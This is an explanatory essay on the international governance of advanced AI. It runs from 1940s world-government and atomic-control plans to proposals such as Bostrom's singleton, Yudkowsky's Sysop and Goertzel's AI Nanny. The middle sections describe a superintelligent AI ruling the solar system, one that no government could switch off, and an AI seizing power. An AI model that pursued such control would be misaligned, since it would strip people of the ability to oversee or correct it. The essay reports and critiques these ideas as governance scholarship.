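# International governance of advanced AI, from world government to institutional analogies

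## World government and specialised agencies before AI

International governance of advanced AI means the rules, agreements and organisations through which states might jointly control the most capable AI systems. The subject mainly concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at human level, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. From about 2000, the first writers on the problem asked what single authority, if any, should govern a world with such machines. By 2023, most proposals started from the narrower question of which existing international agency a new AI body should copy.

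Scientists, diplomats and philosophers debated both world government and specialised agencies in the 1940s, when the dangerous new technology was the atomic bomb. People who write about AI still draw on their arguments and institutions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes world government as "the idea of all humankind united under one common political authority". The phrase normally implies an authority above all states that can make and enforce law. Richard Falk, an international lawyer who opposes the idea, lists what it would need at a minimum: compulsory settlement of disputes by a third party, complete disarmament of states, a global legislature with enforcement powers, and some central leadership. Global governance is a looser arrangement of rules, agencies and agreements by which states manage shared problems without a common government.

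Coercion distinguishes world government from global governance, though real institutions can be hard to classify. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions or military action against a state, which resembles a power of government, but any of its five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto the order. Scholars have mostly moved from the idea of world government to that of global governance, though some are dissatisfied with the change. Thomas Weiss complained in 2009 that the voluntary bodies and networks of global governance were "so obviously inadequate" to the problems they faced.

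### The argument over a world state

The classic case for a world state starts from disputes that nobody has the authority to settle. Dante argued in the early fourteenth century that when two equal rulers quarrel, a third party with authority over both must judge between them. Thomas Hobbes later explained the state itself similarly: people submit to a common power because life without one is too dangerous. If states relate to one another as people did before government, they should presumably submit too, but Hobbes did not extend his argument to them. He thought disorder among states hurts individuals much less than disorder among individuals, since each state still protects its subjects' livelihoods. Nuclear weapons weaken this argument. Daniel Deudney argued in the 1990s that destructive technology had made states as vulnerable as Hobbes's individuals, and Alexander Wendt concluded in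 2003 that a world state was inevitable. Deudney has since turned against a hierarchical world state and prefers a system of mutual restraints. The case for a world state is therefore strongest when a technology exists that no single state can protect its people from.

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known reply in the 1790s. A world republic was his ideal in theory, but in practice he preferred a voluntary federation of free states to one power ruling over all of them. As a government's territory grows, he wrote, its laws lose their force, and "a soulless despotism" follows and finally decays into anarchy. Scholars dispute what he feared. Pauline Kleingeld reads him as opposing only the violent creation of a world state. Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, answers that Kant thought most civil societies began in violence, so the danger must lie in how an established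 world state would govern. On Fang's reading, it would lack two things that help ordinary states reform. With no foreign competitors, its ruler would have no pressing reason to leave people the economic freedom from which public enlightenment grows. Its affairs would also be so remote from daily life that citizens would lose interest in discussing them. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds the modern worry that nobody could emigrate from a bad world government. The absence of other states to compete with or move to looks like the hardest of these problems to answer, because no constitution can remedy it.

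### Federalists and functionalists

After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the idea of a world state briefly had a mass following. Albert Einstein wrote in 1946 that a world government must settle conflicts between nations by judicial decision and hold "the sole disposition of offensive weapons". He had favoured world government before the bomb, and the bomb gave his advocacy momentum. The United World Federalists, an American organisation founded in 1947, wanted to turn the United Nations into a federation with power over armaments. Clarence Streit, a journalist, wanted to begin with a union of democracies and let other countries qualify later.

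These plans met Cold War opposition almost at once. Soviet leaders treated every Western scheme as an attempt to impose American capitalism on the world. The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr shared the goal but thought the world lacked the social cohesion that a common government needs. He feared that a government founded without it would have to rule by authoritarian means.

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political scientist working in London, proposed a way round the problem in his 1943 pamphlet *A Working Peace System*. His theory, called functionalism, holds that international order should grow from agencies that each do one practical job. Rosenboim (2013), in *From the Private to the Public and Back Again*, connects it to the failure of the League of Nations, which in Mitrany's view had tried to impose a theoretical set of rules on an unruly world. He proposed starting instead with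 a need that several countries share and cannot meet alone, such as transport or currency exchange, and setting up an agency to meet it. The agency's authority comes from its function and extends no further, so the states stay sovereign over everything else. Mitrany hoped that enough such agencies would in time "make frontiers meaningless".

He argued that federation would reproduce the faults of the nation-state on a larger scale. Neighbouring countries do not necessarily share interests, and a union of democracies could break up as soon as one member changed its constitution. He also disliked the idea of introducing a new order all at once, and thought functional agencies could start small and adapt.

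Mitrany built this theory for welfare and commerce, and Rosenboim notes that he derived institutions from practical necessities rather than from goals like peace and security. States join a railway or postal agency because each gains by it. But an agency meant to keep states from obtaining a weapon has to refuse them something they may badly want, and Mitrany's theory does little to explain where it would get the power to do so.

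### An international owner for the atom

The first serious attempt to fill that gap came from the United States government. In January 1946 the General Assembly created a twelve-member United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. To prepare the American position, the State Department set up a committee under its second-ranking official, Dean Acheson, and the committee turned to a board of five consultants. The board's chairman, David Lilienthal, was known for running the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public corporation that built dams and sold electricity across several American states. Mitrany had also studied and admired the Authority. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was another member of the board. In March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

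The consultants first considered the obvious scheme, in which states promise not to build bombs and inspectors check that they keep the promise. They unanimously rejected it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains that the work leading to nuclear power and the work leading to a bomb are nearly identical for much of their course, so an inspector would have to judge a government's intentions. A single national plant for separating uranium by diffusion would also need some 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Able scientists would not want a career of policing. Inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind the operators they were supposed to watch, and could not look for a process they had never heard of. The underlying problem was rivalry between states, since each would suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to cheat first.

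Their alternative was to move the dangerous work from nations to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, do all the mining and refining, and build and run every plant that could make material for bombs. It would also do research on atomic explosives, so that it always knew which activities were dangerous. States and companies could run research reactors, make isotopes and eventually generate power, under licence and with fuel leased from the Authority.

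International ownership was supposed to make inspection easy. If states could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to find out where it went, whereas if only the Authority could mine it, any other mine would be a violation in itself. As *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* puts it, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". The consultants therefore expected to need large-scale inspection only for raw materials.

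The consultants did not give the Authority an army. A United Nations guard at its plants "could be little more than a token", according to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. For protection, the plants and stockpiles would be spread among nations, so that a state that seized those on its own soil would gain no immediate advantage over others that could do the same. The seizure would also warn other states, since the consultants thought a year or more would pass before the seizing state had enough weapons to affect a war.

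The proposed authority was closer to Mitrany's single-purpose agency than to a world government. It would have had no legislature and no force of its own, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed leaving as much as possible to nations and private firms. But the authority's purpose would have required it to own and operate an industry inside the territory of sovereign states. The report acknowledged that once the plan was fully working, the United States would lose nearly all its advantages in atomic energy.

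The consultants relied on a mistaken technical assumption to separate safe reactors from dangerous ones. They believed that the Authority could "denature" reactor fuel, or treat it so that nobody could use it in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that this is not possible. Without denaturing, the Authority would probably have had to take over much more of the civil industry than the consultants intended, or accept a larger risk.

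### Penalties, the veto and the vote of December 1946

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the Commission, presented the official American version on 14 June 1946. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946) he kept the Authority and added punishment for five offences, among them illegal possession of a bomb, seizure of the Authority's plants and interference with its work. He also demanded that the Security Council give up the veto in this one field: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued that a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

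Baruch also weakened the Authority's control over raw materials. He spoke of bringing uranium and thorium under its "dominion" and let the form of control vary by deposit, which Zaidi and Dafoe interpret as a concession to private mining. The order of steps favoured the United States, which would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the plan called for a survey of Soviet resources at the start. The Soviet Union would therefore have revealed secrets while the United States could still withdraw having given up little, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a hidden American veto.

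Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a three-page text, the United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). He reversed the order, so that states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own law, and the Security Council veto would stay. Only the United States had bombs to destroy, so it could not accept this.

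The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on cables from Stalin's papers, describes how the Soviet position shifted during the autumn. In October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors that the Soviet side appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council system. By the end of the year Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make day-to-day decisions by majority vote.

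On 30 December 1946 the Commission approved a report built on the American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. (Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place this vote in the Security Council, to which the Commission would then send the report.) *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946), in the *New York Herald Tribune*, described the veto over punishments as the only major point of disagreement. But a cable of the same day from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), lists two further objections by Gromyko. He objected that the report did not place the control system within that of the Security Council, and that it did not make the prohibition of atomic weapons the first step. The last objection was central because the order of steps determined whether the Americans would disarm before or after anyone could check on the Soviet Union.

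The Soviet Union could still veto the report in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan was "a dead letter", according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history.

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the Baruch Plan had enough reasons to fail even without Baruch's clause on the veto. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. By the middle of 1946 the American administration had lost what hope it had in the talks and was continuing them for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe also think the clause was probably worthless strategically, since the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty was the threat of war, whatever the voting rule.

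It is also surprising that such a radical plan became official policy in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to the visible destruction of two cities, the terrible war that had just ended, the new institutions being built after it, and the prestige of the atomic scientists. They caution that this is a single case.

### What was left by 1957

The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949 and Britain followed in 1952. The world had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. During those years, governments returned to the idea of an international agency, but with much smaller ambitions. President Eisenhower proposed one to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. He wanted the nuclear powers to contribute some of their uranium and fissionable material to a common bank for peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was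 established when its Statute took effect in July 1957.

| Power | *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, March 1946 | *The Baruch Plan*, June 1946 | IAEA Statute, 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium and thorium | Authority owns or leases deposits, mines and refines | Authority has "dominion"; form of control varies by deposit | States and firms keep control; agency may hold what members choose to supply |
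| Plants that make bomb material | Authority builds, owns and runs them | Authority manages them and owns the product | States own and run them |
| Research on atomic explosives | Authority conducts it | Authority alone may conduct it | Agency has no role |
| Other nuclear activities | Authority licenses them and leases the fuel | Authority licenses and inspects them | No general licensing; agency inspects projects it assists and those that states submit |
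| Existing bombs | United States hands them over in stages | United States disposes of them once control works | Outside the agency's remit |
| Violations | Seizure gives warning; other states respond | Treaty fixes penalties, with no veto | Agency can withdraw help, suspend a member's privileges and report to the Security Council, where the veto applies |

The 1957 statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency dropped the Baruch Plan's international ownership and its rule that any national uranium mine or enrichment plant was illegal in itself. It also dropped the monopoly on weapons research, the general power to license, the path to disarmament and punishment without a veto. It kept the promotion of peaceful uses and inspection, but inspection now covered only activities that a state had placed under the agency by accepting its help or by agreement. The consultants of 1946 had considered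 and rejected broadly this arrangement, in which inspectors would check an industry owned by national governments. The 1957 version was weaker still, because states could join without promising to forgo the bomb.

The IAEA had the advantage that states were willing to found it, which they never were for the Authority, and its inspection duties grew considerably after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. But people who propose "an IAEA for AI" often argue that the technology is too dangerous for national rivalry, which was an argument for the 1946 plan rather than for the agency founded in 1957.

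### A short chronology of AI, 2000 to 2026

The corresponding debate about AI began roughly half a century later, at first among a few writers with almost no official audience.

- 2001–2006: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and a few others publish on machine superintelligence. In 2006 Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, discusses the "singleton", his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.
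- 2010–2012: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto wins a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and companies begin to invest heavily in the method.
- 2014–2016: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brings the subject to a wide public. A group of technologists founds OpenAI. DeepMind's AlphaGo defeats Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players.
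- 2017–2020: Google researchers publish the transformer, the design behind most later language models. Allan Dafoe's research agenda of 2018 makes "ideal governance" a named topic. OpenAI releases GPT-3.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which passes a million users in less than a week, according to the timeline in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024).
- 2023: GPT-4 appears in March. The leaders of OpenAI suggest in May that superintelligence will eventually need something like the IAEA. Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit in November, and a United Nations advisory body publishes an interim report in December. Microsoft later describes this as a year of "high-level institutional analogies".
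- 2024: The General Assembly adopts its first resolution on AI in March, and the advisory body delivers its final report in September.
- 2025: Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. In August the General Assembly creates a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue among governments, with the dialogue's first session due in Geneva in July 2026.
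- 2026: India hosts the next in the series of AI summits, in New Delhi in February.

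## The singleton and early proposals for a global AI authority

The first writers on governing superintelligence imagined authorities that did not always look like governments, and Bostrom's "singleton" is a general term for them. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. At a minimum, that agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

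World government is only one kind of singleton, since a singleton might have no officials or laws. A world government could also fail to be a singleton. Bostrom's example is a government of the whole Earth that could be threatened by independent space colonies within reach. A more familiar example would be a world parliament whose member states kept their nuclear weapons, since any of those states could defy it.

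Bostrom wanted a broad concept because he thought all singletons would be able to solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but each party has a reason not to. He mentioned arms races, a race to settle space that burns up its resources, and evolutionary pressures that lead to ways of life nobody would choose. He also mentioned a state or small group that gains a decisive technological lead and uses it against everyone else. A singleton might still choose not to solve these problems, and Bostrom accepted that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

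### Which arrangements would count

A democratic world republic and a world dictatorship could both be singletons. Bostrom does not require a singleton to be monolithic, so the republic's citizens could disagree about almost everything and live under very different local rules, as long as no group was strong enough to overturn the republic's decisions by force. The same condition applies to a dictatorship. If the dictator's generals can depose him but the regime goes on ruling the world, then the regime is the agency at the top, and the singleton survives. If the generals' quarrel splits the world into rival territories, the regime evidently lacked a singleton's power to prevent internal threats.

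A superintelligent machine would be a singleton if nothing else could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. The most capable AI system in the world would not qualify if a government could still switch it off. Bostrom adds that such a machine might be almost undetectable in daily life. It could enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise leave people alone.

Bostrom also counts some arrangements with nobody in charge as singletons. A moral code that requires its followers to favour one another, for example, may spread to everyone, because outsiders gain by joining once enough people follow it. He would call the result a singleton if the code were prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour worldwide. Pablo, who created the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term, similarly requires only that humanity behave roughly like a coherent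 agent. Existing norms fall far short of that. Nearly every state condemns slavery, for instance, but states still fight wars. Even a much fuller code seems a doubtful case, because it would contain no procedure for a danger that its followers had not foreseen. If such a code counts as a singleton, "decision-making agency" means little more than a stable pattern of behaviour.

A treaty that controlled only AI chips would not be a singleton, even if every state let inspectors count the specialised chips used to train large AI systems and no state cheated. States would still raise their own taxes, hold their own territory and command their own armies, and a strong state could withdraw. States might therefore solve the coordination problem they most feared without forming a singleton. But if AI came to determine which states were rich and well armed, the body that allotted the chips would gain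 power over much else.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation-states and international organisations. He also thought better surveillance, or one group's decisive lead in AI, could produce one. The historical trend is less smooth than he suggests, since several empires broke up in the twentieth century and the United Nations grew from 51 members to more than 190. The possibility of a decisive lead in AI seems the better reason to expect a singleton, and it does not depend on the trend.

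### Yudkowsky's Sysop

Some of the earliest proposals made the AI itself the authority. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called his version the Sysop, after the system operator who runs a computer network. He was defending it on internet mailing lists by March 2001. The fullest account is in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length study of how to build an AI that reliably benefits people.

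In his scenario, a "Friendly" AI improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. It develops nanotechnology, or molecular-scale machinery, and becomes "one underlying operating system for the Solar System". Every living person may then either stay on Earth or move their mind into a computer and receive an equal share of the solar system's matter. People can do as they like with what they own, but if they try to harm someone without that person's consent, the matter they are using stops responding to their commands, much as a computer blocks an illegal operation.

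Yudkowsky (2001) explained in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* that no one could opt out of the Sysop's control by leaving, because a departing starship would be made of matter the Sysop controlled, and so would anything its crew built at the next star. He did not think this reduced anyone's freedom, and he challenged critics to name one concrete thing they should be able to do that a Sysop would forbid.

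Yudkowsky argued for the Sysop by considering the alternative, in which many superintelligences each run a separate community. If attack is easier than defence, an aggressor will sooner or later appear and overrun the others. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. If defence is easier than attack, the communities are safe from one another, but no outsider can stop a ruler who creates and tortures trillions of victims. His argument therefore did not depend on which side technology would favour. But only the first case concerns everyone's survival, while the second is an argument for humanitarian intervention that someone could accept without thinking that independent powers endanger the world.

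Yudkowsky presented the Sysop as a forecast of what a well-built AI would probably decide to do. He said he would drop the idea if someone showed that neither problem existed, or that a Sysop would not solve them. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, conceded that the scheme would be dangerous if the Sysop had a human mind. He thought humans abuse power because evolution rewarded their ancestors for it, and that a designed mind need not share the trait. Even if he is right, designers might fail to leave the trait out, or an AI could seize power for some other reason.

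Fehlinger (2001), who took part in the March discussion, worried about how long the arrangement would last. The Sysop would have to keep growing to out-think any conspiracy among the people it protected, and over an unlimited time it might change in a way nobody foresaw. He asked whether its subjects could leave it behind if they all agreed to.

Sandberg (2001), in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, compared the Sysop to the enlightened despot of political theory, who needs accurate information about everyone's preferences but can never have it. An AI ruler would have to process about as much information as the society it watched. Society would then have to either stop growing or spend most of its resources monitoring itself. This objection is weaker against a Sysop that only prevents violence, which would need to recognise attacks but could ignore most preferences. Sandberg preferred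 a world that suffers disasters and develops countermeasures as it goes, but this works only for disasters that leave survivors able to learn from them.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, thought nobody knew how to build Yudkowsky's Friendly AI, and he proposed something less ambitious to gain time. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes a machine perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would prevent people from developing technologies that threatened its work, and it would help to abolish disease and scarcity. Its designers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance. It would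 have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel reasoned from five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt technological progress.
2. Progress lets people do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans will become less and less able to monitor technology and stop dangerous uses of it.
4. An AI Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably transform the world for the better.
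5. A permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable.

He acknowledged that the plan would need something like a world government. Either one party would install the Nanny without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more closely than they did in 2011. He argued that an open, international and democratic project would make it less likely that the Nanny's makers would secretly program it to obey them. He had no answer for the case in which someone discovers a fatal flaw just after the machine starts.

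Goertzel developed the idea in a journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). The "Singularity" is the rapid and unpredictable change that he and others expected superhuman AI to bring. He also considers a Nanny that would prevent this change forever, which conflicts with his earlier premise against permanent restraint.

*Nanny AI*, an entry in an online wiki, cites the main technical objection, from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. They argued that making a Nanny safe would require solving most or all of the problems of making a Friendly AI. The objection is strong because a machine that must avoid whatever most people would oppose has to understand human values reliably and keep to them while it controls the world. Goertzel relied on a design in which programmers write the goals explicitly. He admitted that the task might be harder for an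 AI whose designers poorly understood its internal workings, as is the case with the large neural networks that companies later built.

### Bostrom's common good principle

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives more attention to the people and states that might build such a machine. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises his case for collaboration. If several projects are close to success and the winner will gain a great deal, each has a reason to cut back on safety to get ahead of the others. Collaboration would weaken that incentive, slow progress enough for considered responses, and make it easier to share safety ideas and the benefits. Bostrom suggested that a joint international project might have to be almost completely isolated from the rest of the world, though he recognised that such tight security was nearly infeasible.

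He also saw that failure to collaborate could still produce a singleton. If one project wins a decisive lead, its owners may rule everyone. He therefore thought it best to reach an understanding early, while nobody knew who would be ahead. Because governments did not yet take the subject seriously, he proposed starting with a norm he called the common good principle. Under this principle, people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and in keeping with widely shared ethical ideals.

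The principle creates no institution, and it leaves open who would judge whether an ideal is widely shared. One commenter on the reading-group guide predicted that everyone would endorse it beforehand, but that whoever gained an advantage would then decline to share. Bostrom partly anticipates this by advising early commitment, since a project that does not expect to win has good reason to want the winner to be bound by the principle. But a promise made before anyone knows who will win binds the winner only if someone can enforce it later.

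Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, doubted in the same guide that Bostrom's simple model of a race fitted the real one. A secret international project makes less sense if progress in AI is slow and incremental. Customers might also reward safer products, in which case companies would not always have to choose between safety and success.

### Policing a vulnerable world

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), extended the argument to technology in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his main thought experiment, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not keep the secret for long or confiscate all the glass, and even if only a tiny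 fraction of people wanted to destroy a city, many cities would be destroyed.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely enough that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

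He describes three other dangers besides individuals with easy weapons. States might gain a technology that rewards whoever strikes first, and he lists AI as a possible example. Millions of people might each do a little damage that adds up to a disaster, as with a much worse form of global warming. Or a technology might have a hidden risk that even well-coordinated people would overlook.

Bostrom thought that restricting research and changing people's motives would give only partial protection. A general solution would need extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them. To illustrate the policing, he imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send a continuous record to AI systems. When the software detects something suspicious, an officer looks at the recording and can send police or a drone. Bostrom calculates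 that at $140 per person a year the scheme would cost less than 1% of world output. (At market exchange rates, it would have been slightly more than 1%.)

Global governance would deal with states that are themselves dangerous and with states that refuse to police their own people. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a country that rejected surveillance out of respect for privacy would be "a delinquent member of the international community".

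Bostrom's argument supports giving the authority only the powers to suppress acts that almost everyone condemns and to settle disputes between states when failure to settle them would be catastrophic. He notes that a superpower could also fill this role if it were dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency. However, a body that could compel a nuclear-armed state to give way on a vital question of security could probably compel it on most other questions too. It would stay within its narrow mandate only if it chose to or if another power could force it to.

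### The argument from coordination failure

These proposals differ over who should hold power, but they share an argument:

1. For some dangers, one defector is enough. A single state, company or person can cause a catastrophe for everyone, however well the others behave.
2. Independent powers cannot reliably prevent every defection.
3. A single authority could.

If all three premises are true, a single authority would reduce these dangers. Anyone who recommends creating one must also believe that it would not pose an equal or greater danger of its own.

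Sandberg criticized the idea that one defector is enough. He thought it assumed that certain technologies would cause total devastation before anyone could respond. Defences might also improve. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, points out that very good vaccines or protective equipment could guard against an engineered pandemic. Bostrom himself says that with extreme global warming, it would be tolerable for a few polluters to escape control. The premise therefore applies only to some dangers. It would apply to AI if the first hostile superintelligence could overpower everyone else, but it would be much less plausible if other AI systems of similar strength could contain that superintelligence.

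Nuclear weapons provide most of the evidence about whether independent powers can prevent defection. The Baruch Plan failed, and the superpowers' arsenals peaked at some 70,000 warheads, although both sides knew the risk. Decades of negotiation brought only limited disarmament. But only nine states have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945, which Bostrom attributes partly to treaties and nonproliferation efforts. Independent states have thus shown considerable restraint without a guarantee. Whether that is enough depends on how bad a single failure would be. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom fears, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

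The claim that a single authority could prevent defection is hard to assess. *Singleton*, a post on the risks and benefits of one world government, lists nuclear war, pandemics and dangerous technology among the problems that would become easier to handle. A commenter replies that wars between states would become civil wars, secessions and terrorism inside one state, and concludes, "This is not a reduction to a solved problem." By Bostrom's definition, an order that a civil war could break would not be a singleton. The objection therefore doesn't refute the claim that a singleton could prevent defection, but people who set out to found one might get an ordinary world government with the ordinary internal conflicts.

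### A worked example

Suppose ten actors each have an independent 1% chance every year of causing a global catastrophe. Over 50 years, that makes 500 chances of disaster. The probability of avoiding all of them is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the risk of at least one catastrophe is about 99.3%. With one actor, there are only 50 chances, and the risk is about 39.5%.

The single actor is much safer, but mainly because it delays the risk. After 500 years, its risk would also have reached 99.3%. Over the 200 years of Goertzel's Nanny, the risk would be about 87%, so an authority meant to last that long would have to be much less dangerous than each of the powers it replaced.

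The table changes the assumptions one at a time. In the last two rows, permanent tyranny counts as being as bad as a catastrophe.

| Arrangement | Risk per year | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent actors, 1% each | 9.6% | 99.3% |
| One authority, 1% | 1.0% | 39.5% |
| Ten actors, 1% each, whose failures always coincide | 1.0% | 39.5% |
| One actor at 1% and nine at 0.01% | 1.1% | 42.2% |
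| Ten independent actors, 0.1% each | 1.0% | 39.4% |
| One authority, 1%, plus a 1% risk of permanent tyranny | 2.0% | 63.4% |
| One authority, 0.1%, plus a 1% risk of permanent tyranny | 1.1% | 42.5% |

The case for a single authority depends largely on the assumption that companies' failures are independent. If ten companies all train AI with the same hidden flaw, they may fail together, and replacing them with one company doesn't reduce the risk. But companies' risks can also be linked in a way that strengthens the case. In Bostrom's race, each project takes more risks because it has rivals, so removing the rivals would lower the risk from the remaining project.

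It also matters whether the actors pose equal risk. With one careless actor and nine careful ones, the total risk is 42.2%, and merging them all under the careless actor's standards barely reduces it. Stopping only the careless actor would reduce the total risk to 4.4%.

The row with ten actors at 0.1% each represents a successful treaty, in which inspections and agreements cut each state's yearly risk by nine tenths. The world would then be as safe as under the single authority, and all ten states would still be independent. People who argue for a singleton therefore have to show that no treaty could achieve such a reduction. Bostrom's example of the easy nuclear bomb is meant to show this, but it involves millions of potential defectors, whereas only a few states and companies have been able to build the most advanced AI.

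A new risk from the authority itself can reverse the result. Suppose a world authority adds a 1% chance each year of permanent tyranny. If each state's risk is 1%, the authority is still the better choice, because the total risk is 63.4% with it and 99.3% without it. If each state's risk is only 0.1%, the authority is slightly worse, with a total risk of 42.5% compared with 39.4% if the states are left alone. Nobody knows any of these numbers well enough to decide the question by calculation.

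### The objection from permanent tyranny

Bryan Caplan, an American economist, argued that a world government could easily be worse than the dangers it was meant to prevent. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan 2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited, concerns the danger of a state that tries to control all of life and never loses power. Past regimes of this kind had trouble with succession. In a post for the economics website Econlib (2005), Caplan argues that a totalitarian state lasts only if its future leaders remain believers. But while free countries exist, the state has to let those future leaders learn from the outside world or fall behind its rivals, and what they see abroad demoralises them. A world government would have no rivals, so it could shut out these influences without falling behind. He concludes that the great political danger is "movement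 in the direction of world government".

Caplan also distrusts the motive for unification. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explains that he saw fascism and communism as movements whose followers believed that a grave danger demanded great sacrifices. Fear of a global catastrophe could serve the same purpose. In a 2008 Econlib post, he quotes his estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. Spread evenly, that is about 0.005% a year, far below the tyranny risk in the worked example, but it also covers futures in which nobody creates a world government. Someone deciding whether to create one needs the probability of tyranny once it exists, which must be higher.

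Bostrom had already made much of this case. In *What is a Singleton?* he warns that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. Like the critics of a world state, he notes that a bad singleton would have no competitors, its people would have nowhere to emigrate, and there would be no foreign ideas or happier neighbours to inspire reform. He adds that surveillance and mind control might make a singleton permanently stable. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* he describes world government as a possible "single point of failure" that a harmful ideology or interest group could capture. He declines to say whether the benefits outweigh such dangers.

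*Singleton* replies that history suggests dictatorships are not very stable and that severe turns for the worse become unlikely after the first few generations of leaders. But its own discussion weakens this reply. It asks whether the communist governments of eastern Europe would have collapsed if their people had not left in large numbers, and people in a singleton would have nowhere to go. Tokugawa Japan, one of the isolated societies it recommends studying, fits Caplan's theory better than the reply, because the regime lasted more than 250 years and fell soon after American warships ended its isolation.

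According to 80,000 Hours, a regime seeking permanent rule would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. No totalitarian state has come close. That is reassuring in a world of separate states, but a regime that captured a world authority built for safety would start with the dominance that earlier tyrants lacked. Advanced AI might also help it overcome the other obstacles by monitoring everyone and replacing the soldiers and officials whose loyalty rulers have always needed.

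Other replies depend on the design of the authority. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could preserve a variety of societies within itself, so that people could still compare them. Goertzel would limit the Nanny's term to 200 years. These safeguards would help against gradual decay in an authority that still wanted to honour them, but would do little against one that had already gone bad, since by definition nobody else could force a singleton to keep its promises. A treaty among states that retain real power is safer in this respect, though easier to break.

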